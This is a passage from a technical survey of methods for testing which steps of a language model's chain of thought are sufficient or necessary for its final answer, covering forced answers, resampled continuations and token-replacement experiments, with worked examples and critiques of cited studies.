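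Measuring the missing baseline takes care because models often reason even when asked for the answer alone, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, and the models still wrote long replies to a third of the mathematics questions, many of them with reasoning. For a stricter baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and let the model write at most 16 more tokens, which is a forced answer with $k=0$.

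The choice matters most for strong models. On the numeric problems in MATH-500, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, scored only 2.7 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer. Its forced answers were still correct on most of the problems it could solve with reasoning, so a test that began at $k=1$ would probably find a critical prefix of one step for most of its correct chains. The open-weight models needed the reasoning much more, and their forced answers were correct only about a quarter of the time.

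The sufficiency of the prompt also varies by task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before the first sentence of each chain of thought and after every sentence. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the forced answer never changed in 98 percent of chains about which software tool to use, 59 percent of those on multiple-choice questions and 19 percent of those on numerical problems. The paper's headline figure, that answers change in 32 percent of queries, is an average over these three tasks and a fourth, writing search queries.

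Other studies find the same spread. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model that predicts future events gave its usual answer on 67 percent of questions when it had to answer without reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain on MMLU, a benchmark of general exam questions, but that harder questions required the reasoning. An experimenter should therefore report the result at $k=0$ alongside every later one. If the prompt alone already gives the target answer, the chain may still contain a valid argument, but the model didn't need that argument to give the answer.

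### Lucky guesses and the first success

Taking the smallest successful $k$ favours lucky guesses. Suppose a model needs all 60 steps of a chain to solve a problem, but at each earlier cut its forced answer has a 5 percent chance of being correct by accident. If we treat 60 such chances as independent, the probability of at least one false success is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95.$$

In about half of such chains, a false success would occur by the 14th cut, and the measured redundancy would be at least 77 percent even though the chain needs every step. The problem is worse when there are few possible answers. In the example of 91, a guess of "no" after the first step would reduce the critical prefix from three steps to one.

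Real cuts are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so a model that gives a wrong answer at one cut will often repeat it at the next. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* also tests at most 30 cuts per chain, which would lower the probability in the calculation to 79 percent. Still, an accidental success can only make the critical prefix shorter, so the bias is always in the same direction.

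On the numerical problems, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per chain. More than three times per chain, the answer changed and then returned to its earlier value within a few steps. The researchers recorded the most probable answer at each cut, so random sampling did not cause these reversals. Small additions to the text were enough to change which answer was most probable. When the researchers counted a change only after the new answer had held for several steps in a row, they found fewer than two changes per chain.

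*How Much Thinking is Enough?* itself reports evidence that early successes may not last. More than 70 percent of the MATH-500 chains by QwQ-32B and Qwen3 have their critical prefix in the first tenth of the text. Yet in a separate test of 120 correct chains per model, the forced answers reached 75 to 85 percent accuracy only when at least half of the chain was kept. If early successes persisted, accuracy should have reached about that level much earlier in the chain. The comparison is uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the model or the outside reader gave the answers in the second test.

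Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, use a stricter definition, looking for the earliest cut after which the forced answer stays the same until the end of the chain. With a 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this point was most often about 80 percent of the way through the chain on both GSM8K and MATH-500, about 90 percent on harder science and mathematics problems, and near zero on simple factual questions. These results suggest that about a fifth of a typical mathematics chain is redundant, compared with 61 to 93 percent in the table above. The studies also differed in their models, their targets and how they divided the text, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

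Requiring persistence has the opposite bias, because a single wrong answer late in the chain can hide a long run of correct ones. Suppose that a model's answer is settled from the start, but each forced answer has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. With 60 cuts, about half of all chains will have at least one wrong answer among the final 14, so the model's answer will appear to settle more than three-quarters of the way through those chains.

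It is also not enough for the answer to persist for a while. Liu and Wang tried stopping the model as soon as ten consecutive forced answers agreed. The accuracy of the same 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 fell from 91 to 55 percent, so many of those stable answers were wrong and would have changed later. A correct answer can also change to a wrong one. Asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, the model wrote the correct name, Moira Kelly, rejected it, and ended with Julie Kavner, so a correct answer that disappears later in the chain is not always a guess.

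Sampling several answers at each cut helps to separate these cases. A greedy forced answer may have a probability of only 0.3 if the remaining probability is divided among many alternatives, and twenty sampled answers would reveal this. The experimenter can set a threshold in advance, such as at least 18 of the 20 answers matching the target. A prefix that gives the target 5 percent of the time would almost never pass. To allow for occasional failures, she can require most of the later cuts to pass, not all.

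### Scoring the probability of the answer

If the model's token probabilities are available, the experimenter can avoid sampling. She appends the target answer to the prefix and answer prompt, then multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer if forced to answer at that point.

The product has a drawback when answers differ in length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of one token scores 0.9 and an answer of ten tokens scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the first and reject the second, although the model is equally confident of each token. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SuCo*, therefore use the geometric mean. For an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, after question $q$ and the first $k$ steps $r_{1:k}$, the score is

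$$S(k)=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(a_j\mid q,r_{1:k},a_{<j})\right)^{1/m},$$

which is 0.9 for both answers. (Their appendix gets the direction of the problem wrong: it claims that the plain product reaches the threshold too early for long answers, when it reaches it too late.)

An ordinary average would also remove the effect of length, but high probabilities on easy tokens can make up for a low one on a hard token. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, where the first two are formatting and the third is the number that matters. Their ordinary average is 0.66, and their geometric mean is 0.21.

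The geometric mean does not fully solve this problem. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.99 and the other has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.79, but the model would write the whole answer only 9 percent of the time. Long answers with a lot of predictable text can therefore pass even when the decisive digit is unlikely. Reporting the product as well, or scoring only the part of the answer that distinguishes it from the alternatives, is a better way to test whether a prefix settles the answer.

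Wang and colleagues define the minimal sufficient chain as the shortest prefix whose score reaches a threshold. The threshold ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and is higher for problems with longer chains. They include the empty prefix, which provides the baseline that the redundancy ratio lacks. In their training set of 270,011 examples, 40.7 percent ended up with no reasoning. This overstates how often the prompt was enough, because the procedure also discards any prefix of five sentences or fewer. That rule affected 6.7 percent of examples. The chains came from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, so the scores often measure a chain's effect on a model that didn't write it.

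*SuCo* aims to train models to reason more briefly, and Wang and colleagues chose the geometric mean by comparing how well models performed after training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 45.7 percent when trained on prefixes selected with the geometric mean, 43.1 percent with the arithmetic mean, and 40.1 percent with the product. Trained on complete chains, it reached 38.4 percent. Because these results measure how useful the selected text is for training, and another model rewrote the prefixes first, they don't show which score best identifies the point where an answer becomes settled.

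In an example that Wang and colleagues plot, the score falls quickly after reaching the threshold, as the model starts to express doubt and recheck its work. The first crossing can therefore be temporary, just as a first correct answer can be, so the full curve of $S(k)$ is more informative than the crossing point.

*LIFT* (2025) uses the drop in log-probability when a step and everything after it are removed:

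$$\log P(a\mid q,r_{1:N})-\log P(a\mid q,r_{1:i-1}).$$

A small drop means the text before step $i$ supports the answer almost as well as the full chain. But the measure is relative, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gets the same score as a fall from 0.08 to 0.02, although the answer was never likely in the second case. It therefore measures what the rest of the chain adds and cannot by itself show that a prefix is sufficient.

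### When a partial chain is worse than none

*Broken Chains* suggests that including more of the reasoning chain can lower accuracy, which makes the forced-answer test harder to interpret. The paper measures how many tokens each of four models normally uses, then limits them to 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of that number. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.2 was correct 53 percent of the time without explicit reasoning, but only 17 percent with a reasoning chain limited to half its usual length. At the 10 percent limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67 percent without reasoning and 17 percent with it. Grok 4.1 was an exception and scored 83 percent with reasoning at the same limit.

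According to the paper, an incomplete chain misleads the model, for instance by leaving it with premises but no conclusion. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it imposes a token limit and describes no prompt that makes the model answer when it reaches the limit. A model that runs out of tokens in the middle of a calculation may give no answer, which counts as a failure even if the text so far would have supported the correct one. The condition without reasoning relies on instructions, and Ariel and colleagues showed that models often reason despite being told not to, so some of the 53 percent may come from answers that included reasoning. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a small sample of 30 problems per condition.

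Even with these problems, the results give reason for caution in interpreting a failed forced answer. The prefix may lack what the model needs, or it may contain enough for the model to finish the problem with a few more lines of working. The model may also fail because its training gave it little practice at answering halfway through a calculation. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes a related limitation of its own early-answer test, which is that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question. Using the same answer prompt at every cut keeps the cuts comparable but does not remove this effect.

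If partial reasoning can make answers worse, sufficiency may also rise and fall along the chain. A model might answer correctly from the prompt alone, incorrectly after ten steps and correctly again after thirty. The critical prefix would then be very short, but some longer prefixes would not be sufficient. In the base-16 problem, a forced answer after the sentence "5×4=20 bits" would very likely be 20. That answer would fairly reflect what the text supported at that point, even though the model's final answer was 19.

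## Testing sufficiency by letting the model continue from each prefix

A forced answer shows what a model can answer at the moment of interruption. An experimenter who wants to know where the reasoning was heading can leave it open instead. She cuts the chain after token $t$, lets the model reason on until it answers by itself, and repeats this many times with new random draws. The share of rollouts that end in the target answer estimates

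$$C(t)=P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{prompt and first }t\text{ tokens of the chain}).$$

Letting the model continue from a prefix measures the prefix's sufficiency directly, without an artificial interruption. Repeating the test at every token or sentence gives a curve that starts at the model's ordinary rate of giving the target answer and ends at 0 or 1, because the finished text contains one answer.

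Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this quantity the potential of a prefix. They estimate it from 128 rollouts per prefix, with the correct answer as the target. They note that it resembles the value function of reinforcement learning, which rates a state by the reward that tends to follow it.

The experimenter has to sample the rollouts, because a greedy run resumed from one of its own prefixes should reproduce the same text, apart from rounding effects. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) continues greedy chains from many intermediate points, both greedily and at temperature 1, and only the temperature 1 runs give the model a real chance to reach a different answer.

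### Plateaus, drifts and jumps

Before the model picks its next token, $C(t)$ is the average of the values it could take afterwards, weighted by the probability of each token:

$$C(t)=\sum_w P(w\mid\text{prefix})\,C(t,w),$$

where $C(t,w)$ is the value once token $w$ has been added. No single term can exceed the total, so $C(t,w)\le C(t)/P(w\mid\text{prefix})$. A token that the model had a 95 percent chance of writing can therefore lift the curve from 0.30 to 0.32 at most. A jump from 0.30 to 0.90 requires a token with a probability of one third or less. Jumps mark places where the model could easily have written something else. The same limit applies to whole sentences, if we count together all the wordings that do the same work.

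Text on a plateau can be necessary for the target answer even though it leaves the chance of that answer unchanged. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model needs in order to answer and always gets right. The curve stays flat across the multiplication because nearly every rollout that starts before it also includes it.

In a drift, the curve rises or falls slowly because many tokens each contribute a little. One chain by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on a competition problem about a box, contains a drift and several jumps. The curve rises steadily while the model sets up the equations, then drops sharply when it tries an unhelpful inequality. It jumps when the model identifies a symmetry, and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation. The last jump comes at a simple arithmetic step that this model often gets wrong, even though it reliably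 handles the harder arithmetic just before it. The curve measures what is difficult for the model, which can differ from what looks difficult to a reader.

If the curve stays near zero until the end and then rises sharply, the model has probably guessed. In one such chain, a small Qwen3 model reasoned at length without progress, then answered 80 and wrote that its reasoning did not support the answer.

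Bachmann and colleagues counted these shapes among correct chains on AIME 2024, leaving out problems that a model always solved:

| Model | Sharp drop | Never falls noticeably | Sharp rise | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 42% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 15% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 17% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
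| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |

They conclude that reasoning models have more sharp drops and more erratic curves. The table supports this only within the Qwen family. Both Llama models, which are not reasoning models, have sharp drops more often than Qwen3-32B.

The paper also proves that the average curve over all correct chains never falls, and connects this to the idea that reasoning accumulates evidence. But the result holds for any random process. Suppose $C(t)$ is 0.5 and the next token is equally likely to take it to 0.8 or to 0.2. The average over all runs stays at 0.5. Among the runs that end correctly, 80 percent went to 0.8, so their average is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The average rises because only successful runs are selected, so it would also rise for a model that chose its answer by tossing a coin.

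### Settled or readable

Letting the model continue freely from a prefix tests whether the prefix already determines the outcome, while forcing an immediate answer tests whether the model can work out the answer from the text so far. A model that has found the right method but not yet done the calculations may be almost certain to answer correctly if allowed to continue, but still fail if forced to answer immediately.

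In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both forced answers and free continuation on the same prefixes. Three stronger models wrote the chains, and four weaker ones took over after each tenth of the text. On AIME problems, 94.5 percent of the first correct forced answers came only once the chain had stated the answer, while 88.1 percent of the first successes with free continuation came before that point. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with multi-part answers, the prefix contained on average 83 percent of the parts at the first correct forced answer and 38 percent at the first success with free continuation.

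Some of the early successes on AIME don't depend on the prefix, since the weaker models solve between 16 and 46 percent of the problems without one. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where a model failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that ended before the answer appeared. Of 494 such prefixes, 235 mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem, and 234 supplied partial results. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

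*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests stability by requiring forced answers to remain correct at every later cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses early exits to look for the step at which a model commits to its final answer, and usually finds a single pivotal step. Both follow the one chain the model wrote. An answer that stays the same along that chain might still have changed in many other continuations, and only new rollouts can reveal this.

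### Forking tokens

This form of the method goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, in which Eric Bigelow and colleagues studied GPT-3.5. The model first wrote one answer using greedy decoding. At each position in that text, the researchers took up to ten of the most probable tokens, ignoring any with a probability below 5 percent. They put each token at that position and sampled 30 rollouts from there. A second model extracted the final answer from each rollout.

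This gives a separate distribution of answers for each candidate token. To get one distribution per position, the researchers weighted each candidate's distribution by the candidate's probability, as in the equation for $C(t)$. If a token with probability 0.7 leads to the target answer 90 percent of the time, and the only other candidate, with probability 0.3, leads to it 20 percent of the time, the combined figure is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$. Unlikely tokens get as many rollouts as likely ones, so the experimenter can see which answers they would have led to.

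The published formula also weights each sampled rollout by its probability. This counts the probability twice, because likely texts already appear more often in a sample. Suppose the model reaches answer A through one text with probability 0.5, and answer B through five texts with probability 0.1 each. Counting the samples would give each answer a share of about half, but the extra weights raise A's share to 83 percent. Long texts differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so if the calculations followed the formula, a few rollouts may have dominated each estimate and made some changes look more sudden than they were.

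The researchers then looked for abrupt changes automatically. They reduced the distribution $o_t$ at each position to its distance from the distribution at the start, $y_t=\lVert o_0-o_t\rVert_2$. A statistical model divided this series into straight segments, each with its own level and slope, and estimated the number and location of the breaks between them. The researchers accepted a break if the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9. This method can miss a sudden switch between answers because it only measures distance from the start. For example, if three answers begin equally likely, certainty in the first and certainty in the second are equally far from the start, so a switch between them would not show.

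The test used 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of questions with at least one break was 63 percent for joining the last letters of names, 43 percent for MMLU exam questions, 32 percent for HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and about 30 percent for two sets of math word problems. It was 7 percent for short stories and zero for tracking a coin through a series of flips.

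Some breaks are easy to understand. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most frequent outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. From then on, nearly all rollouts ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 but gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54 percent and "8" had 29 percent, so the answer depended largely on chance even after the reasoning was complete.

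Other forks occurred at tokens with no bearing on the problem, including spaces and opening brackets. In one word problem about electricity bills, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start but had disappeared along the way. A bracket can change the answer by making some kinds of sentence more likely to follow than others.

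### Tokens that settle a failure

Shortly before, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, had applied a similar test to wrong solutions. They sampled 64 rollouts after every token of a chain that ended in a wrong answer. The critical token is the first one from which none of the 64 rollouts is correct, provided that fewer than 5 percent are correct from each later token. This second condition allows at most three correct rollouts in 64, which excludes most temporary dips in the success rate.

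In the paper's main example, the word "owed" in a word problem leads to a wrong answer in every rollout, while "paid" in the same place often leads to the correct one. The prefix ending in "owed" is sufficient for failure, but not necessarily for any particular wrong answer, because the rollouts may reach different ones.

Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Lin and colleagues found a critical token in all 100 of the MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, which they take as proof that critical tokens exist. In any wrong solution, the rate of correct continuations has to reach zero somewhere, at the latest when the model writes the wrong answer, so the interesting result is where it happens. In 65 percent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 percent of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the error. In 56 of the MATH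 solutions it came before the marked error, so the model could no longer recover even before it made a visible mistake. In another 31 it came after the marked error, so the model could still recover for a while after the mistake.

The researchers then banned the critical token at its position and let the model choose another. About 30 percent of single rollouts were now correct, and more than 90 percent of the problems had at least one correct rollout out of 64. The second figure follows almost entirely from the definition of a critical token. Because it is the first token to meet the conditions, at least one of the 64 rollouts from the token before it must have succeeded.

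The 30 percent is more informative, but it does not measure how likely the solution was to succeed before the critical token. If the model had a 90 percent chance of writing that token and a 30 percent success rate with the alternatives, then by the averaging rule its success rate just before the token was only 3 percent. Replacing the token also left about 70 percent of rollouts wrong. A token can therefore complete a prefix that is sufficient for failure but be necessary for that failure only to a limited degree.

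### Calculations or plans?

Bogdan and colleagues studied sentences rather than tokens, in long reasoning chains rather than short answers. For each of ten problems, they took one correct and one incorrect chain by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. At every sentence, they forced 100 answers and sampled 100 free rollouts. They left out the last part of each chain, where more than 98 percent of rollouts agreed.

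The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forced answers just before and just after it. Counterfactual importance uses free rollouts. One group keeps the sentence $S_i$. The other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place, and only rollouts in which $T_i$ has a different meaning count:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

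Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence is kept, and $A'$ is the final answer when a different sentence takes its place. A separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data. Suppose 40 percent of rollouts with a different sentence give the answer 19 and 60 percent give 20, while with the original sentence 80 percent give 19 and 20 percent give 20. The importance is then $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)\approx0.38$. If the original sentence also led to 19 in 40 percent of rollouts and 20 in 60 percent, the importance would be zero.

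When the model is forced to answer after each prefix, its answer changes most at calculations, but when it continues freely, the most important sentences are those that make a plan or express doubt and backtrack. A smaller Llama-based reasoning model showed the same pattern.

The averaging rule explains much of the disagreement. Once the text sets out a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will usually carry out the conversion. The plan therefore changes where the rollouts end, while the calculation that follows has little further effect because it was already likely. The calculation's counterfactual importance is also low, because a model that writes something else at that point can do the calculation a sentence later. A forced answer leaves no room for this, so the model has to guess until the prefix includes the calculation, when it can copy the result.

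Forcing an answer identifies the step that makes the result available, while free continuation identifies the step that makes it likely, so neither ranking is the true list of important steps. Free continuation is the better test for finding where a model could have gone another way, but it would be a poor guide to which calculations can be deleted.

Counterfactual importance is least reliable for calculations. When the context nearly determines a sentence, as it often does in a calculation, most resampled sentences mean the same as the original and the filter discards them. Fewer than ten rollouts may remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate is then very noisy. The ten problems were chosen because the model solves them only some of the time, so the results may not carry over to problems it solves reliably.

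### The curve for the base-16 problem

The two tests give different results on the chain about the number of bits in the base-16 number 66666. The target is the correct answer, 19. The share of rollouts that end in 19 declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model is working toward an answer of 20. Sentence 12 mentions a possible leading zero, but even this does not reverse the decline.

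The curve jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. At that point, 19 has not yet appeared in the text as an answer, and the model has not computed any digits of the decimal value. Forcing an answer immediately after this sentence doesn't reveal its importance at all, because the model then has only the figure of 20 to go on.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote when they resampled it at this point. Two proposed a conversion, one to decimal and one "step by step", and led to correct answers, while the other three led to wrong answers. One rollout failed even though it began by writing the first digit as 0110, which shows the zero that causes the difficulty. Each sentence has only one rollout, so these examples illustrate how the answer can change with the sentence but don't measure how often it does.

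The model reaches 19 in sentence 41, but sentence 71 still leaves open which figure is correct, and the rollouts do not all agree until after sentence 73. If forced to answer after sentence 41, the model would probably give 19, but for another 30 sentences, further reasoning could still have led it to a different answer.

### The model's skill and the prefix's content

When a model continues freely from a prefix, it can work out for itself whatever the experimenter cut, a weakness that forced answers largely avoid. Suppose a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time from the prompt alone. Its curve will start at 0.95 and probably stay near there, whether the prefix contains half a proof or a page of harmless remarks. The high score correctly measures the prefix's sufficiency, but the reasoning in the prefix may have added nothing to what the model could already do with the prompt.

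Cheng and colleagues saw this on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions. With free continuation, the weaker models did well even without a prefix. Forcing an answer did not remove the problem, since 64 percent of the first correct forced answers came before the chain had stated the answer. The models could use prior knowledge or choose a likely option.

Recovery also happens within a chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate a key idea after an experimenter has removed the sentence containing it. The paper calls a sentence resilient if the experimenter has to intervene again and again to keep its content from returning. It proposes a stricter measure that compares the original only with rollouts in which the idea never reappears. (How the choice of replacement affects such tests is a separate matter.)

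*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts chains of thought at a fixed fraction of their length and has the model rewrite the rest. The original answer reappears more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, probably because a competent model tends to reach the correct answer from many prefixes, while a wrong answer depends more on a particular mistake in the text. If so, equal sufficiency scores for a correct and a wrong answer do not mean that the two prefixes contributed equally.

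As with forced answers, the simplest safeguard is to compare every later value with the baseline, $C(0)$. A rise from 0.10 to 0.90 shows that something in the chain made a large difference, but a later value of 0.90 doesn't show this if the baseline was already 0.90.

Another approach is to give the prefix to a model that cannot solve the problem alone. Bachmann and colleagues gave the small Qwen3-0.6B partial chains from much stronger models, and as little as 20 percent of a chain enabled it to solve problems it had previously failed, so the improvement must come largely from the text. However, this result shows how the prefix helps a weaker model, and the model that wrote the chain may not have needed it.

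## Testing necessity by replacing a token

To test whether a token was necessary, the experimenter samples many rollouts with the original token in place and many with a different token there, and compares how often each group ends in the target answer. The text before the token stays the same, and the model writes everything after it again. The original run alone cannot serve as the comparison, because even an unedited rerun can end differently, as in the favourite-colour example. If $s$ is the text before the position, $w$ the original token and $w'$ the replacement, the necessity of $w$ relative to $w'$ is

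$$N(w,w')=P(a\mid s,\,do(x=w))-P(a\mid s,\,do(x=w')).$$

A well-chosen replacement can also show how the model uses a token. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do long multiplication digit by digit. They then changed one number in the working and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first product is 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result that follows from the false carry. This is better evidence that the model uses the carry than an arbitrary change of answer, which might only mean that the edit had confused the model. Other numbers in the working had no such role. When multiplying by 1, the model copied the other number, so a false carry did not change the product. Such shortcuts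 were the most common reason an edit failed to have the expected effect.

### Rewriting the later text or keeping it

The experimenter could also change the token and keep the rest of the original chain, so that the model writes only the final answer. This takes much less compute, but it leaves out any effect the token has on the answer by changing later parts of the chain.

A token can influence the answer through the text that the model writes after it, or because the model looks back at the token itself when it answers. Rewriting the later text captures both, which is the total effect. Keeping the later text captures only the second, the direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out Pearl's formal definitions of these effects. Applied to a token with original later text $z$, they are

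$$\text{total}=P(a\mid do(w))-P(a\mid do(w')),$$
$$\text{direct}=P(a\mid do(w),do(z))-P(a\mid do(w'),do(z)),$$

with the text before the token the same throughout. Pearl calls the second a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter chooses the value of $z$.

In the chain about whether 91 is prime, replacing "Try" with "So" lowered the chance of the answer "no" from 60 to 10 percent, a total effect of 50 percentage points. If the experimenter makes the same replacement but keeps the later text, the chain still contains "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime". The model will almost certainly answer "no", so the direct effect is close to zero. The token changed the answer by changing the later text, which this test holds constant.

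Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, used the test that takes less compute on grade-school word problems. They replaced one span of the reasoning, such as a calculation, with meaningless filler tokens, kept everything else and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. Calculations of the form "x = y = z" were 11 times as common among the spans with the largest drops as among those with small drops. Sentences that set up an equation, such as "let x denote", were about a third as common. The paper concludes that these sentences are scaffolding and not causally important. But a set-up sentence affects the answer mainly through the equations that follow it, and those were still in the text, so the test could hardly have shown it to be important.

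The paper calls a span critical if the answer's log-probability falls by more than 500, which means the probability shrinks by a factor of more than $10^{217}$. A drop that large is hard to believe for an answer of a few tokens, so it is safer to read the scores as a ranking.

The direct effect can be larger than the total effect. If the experimenter changes "13" to "12" in the chain about 91 and lets the model continue, the model may correct the mistake. It can't do so when the later text is held fixed. If the later steps use the number without restating the answer, the false number may then affect the answer more than it would in a free continuation.

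If the later text is kept, it should at least not reveal the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* before a related test that deletes steps. They removed every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, as well as all text after the point where the model had enough to answer.

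### Three definitions of necessity

Most tokens have several plausible replacements, and different replacements may lead to different answers. Researchers have combined the results into three definitions of necessity, and a token can be necessary under one but not another.

Suppose the original token leads to the target answer 90 percent of the time. One alternative has a probability of 0.2 and leads to the target answer 85 percent of the time, and another has a probability of 0.1 and does so 10 percent of the time. Let $p$ be the success rate of the original token, $p_i$ the success rate of alternative $i$, and $\pi_i$ the probability that the model gives that alternative.

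| A token is necessary if | Fall in success | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| every plausible alternative fails | $p-\max_i p_i$ | 0.05 |
| the average over alternatives falls | $p-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i p_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$ | 0.30 |
| some plausible alternative fails | $p-\min_i p_i$ | 0.80 |

Under the first definition, the token is not necessary, because the model could have written another token and done almost as well. Under the second, the average success rate of the alternatives is $(0.2\times0.85+0.1\times0.10)/0.3=0.60$, so the token raises the success rate by 0.30. Under the third, the token looks decisive, because replacing it with the worst alternative lowers the success rate by 0.80.

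The first definition identifies tokens the model could not have done without. The third identifies places where a plausible mistake would have changed the answer. Both depend on how many alternatives the experimenter tries, because each additional one can only make the token look less necessary under the first definition and more necessary under the third. The average is less sensitive to adding an unlikely alternative, and it estimates what would usually have happened if the model had been unable to write the original token. It is therefore the best single number for most explanations, although it does not show how the two alternatives in the example differ. Listing the success rate of each alternative avoids this problem.

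### Why a jump in the curve is not enough

Sampling rollouts just before and just after a token might seem to give the same information as replacing it. But the rollouts from before the token include many in which the model writes that same token again. If the original token in the example has the remaining probability of 0.7, the success rate before it is $0.7\times0.90+0.3\times0.60=0.81$. Writing the token raises this to 0.90, a change of only 0.09, although replacing the token lowers success by 0.30. In general,

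$$\text{change at the token}=(1-P(w\mid s))\times\text{fall when replaced},$$

where the fall is the one under the averaging definition. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the visible change is one hundredth of the effect of replacing it.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens that trigger failure by comparing the success rates before and after each token. A cliff token only has to cause a sharp fall in the chance of a correct answer, whereas almost no rollout recovers after the critical tokens of Lin and colleagues. Ko and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts at each position and required a fall of more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise. In one problem, a Llama model had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most continuations from there were wrong.

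They then sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token of each wrong solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60 percent of the rollouts from before the token were correct, compared with 23 percent of those from after it. The model could still write the same token again in the first group, so preventing this would probably have widened the gap.

Some of the other cliff tokens cannot be genuine. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the token was the model's top choice and met a certainty criterion equivalent to a probability above 0.99. According to the formula, such a token can lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. Yet 48 percent of the cliff tokens they found for Qwen3-8B, and 45 percent for Gemma-3-4B, were deterministic. Most of these must be sampling noise, which will sometimes exceed the threshold when a test covers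 hundreds of positions.

### Critical Token Fine-tuning

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, applied the first definition on a large scale. Their aim was to improve models. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on worked solutions and learns to give a higher probability to every token in them. Ruan and colleagues wanted the model to learn only from the tokens on which a correct answer depends. Their method, Critical Token Fine-tuning, has four steps:

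1. The model solves the problems in the GSM8K training set by greedy decoding, and the researchers keep the solutions with a correct final answer.
2. At each position in a solution, they replace the token with the model's second most probable token and, separately, with its third.
3. The model continues greedily from each replacement to a new answer.
4. If both new answers are wrong, the original token is critical.

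In symbols, let $\tilde Y_t^{(j)}$ be the solution that results from putting the $j$-th most probable token at position $t$, and let $\mathcal F$ be 1 if its answer matches the correct answer $A$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$c_t=\mathbb 1\!\left[\bigwedge_{j=2}^{k}\mathcal F\big(\tilde Y_t^{(j)},A\big)=0\right],\qquad k=3.$$

The sign $\bigwedge$ means "and", so $c_t$ is 1 only if every replacement fails. In the paper's illustration, changing "calculate" to "determine" leaves the answer correct, so "calculate" is not critical. Changing "consider" to "break" leads to a wrong answer. Training then minimizes

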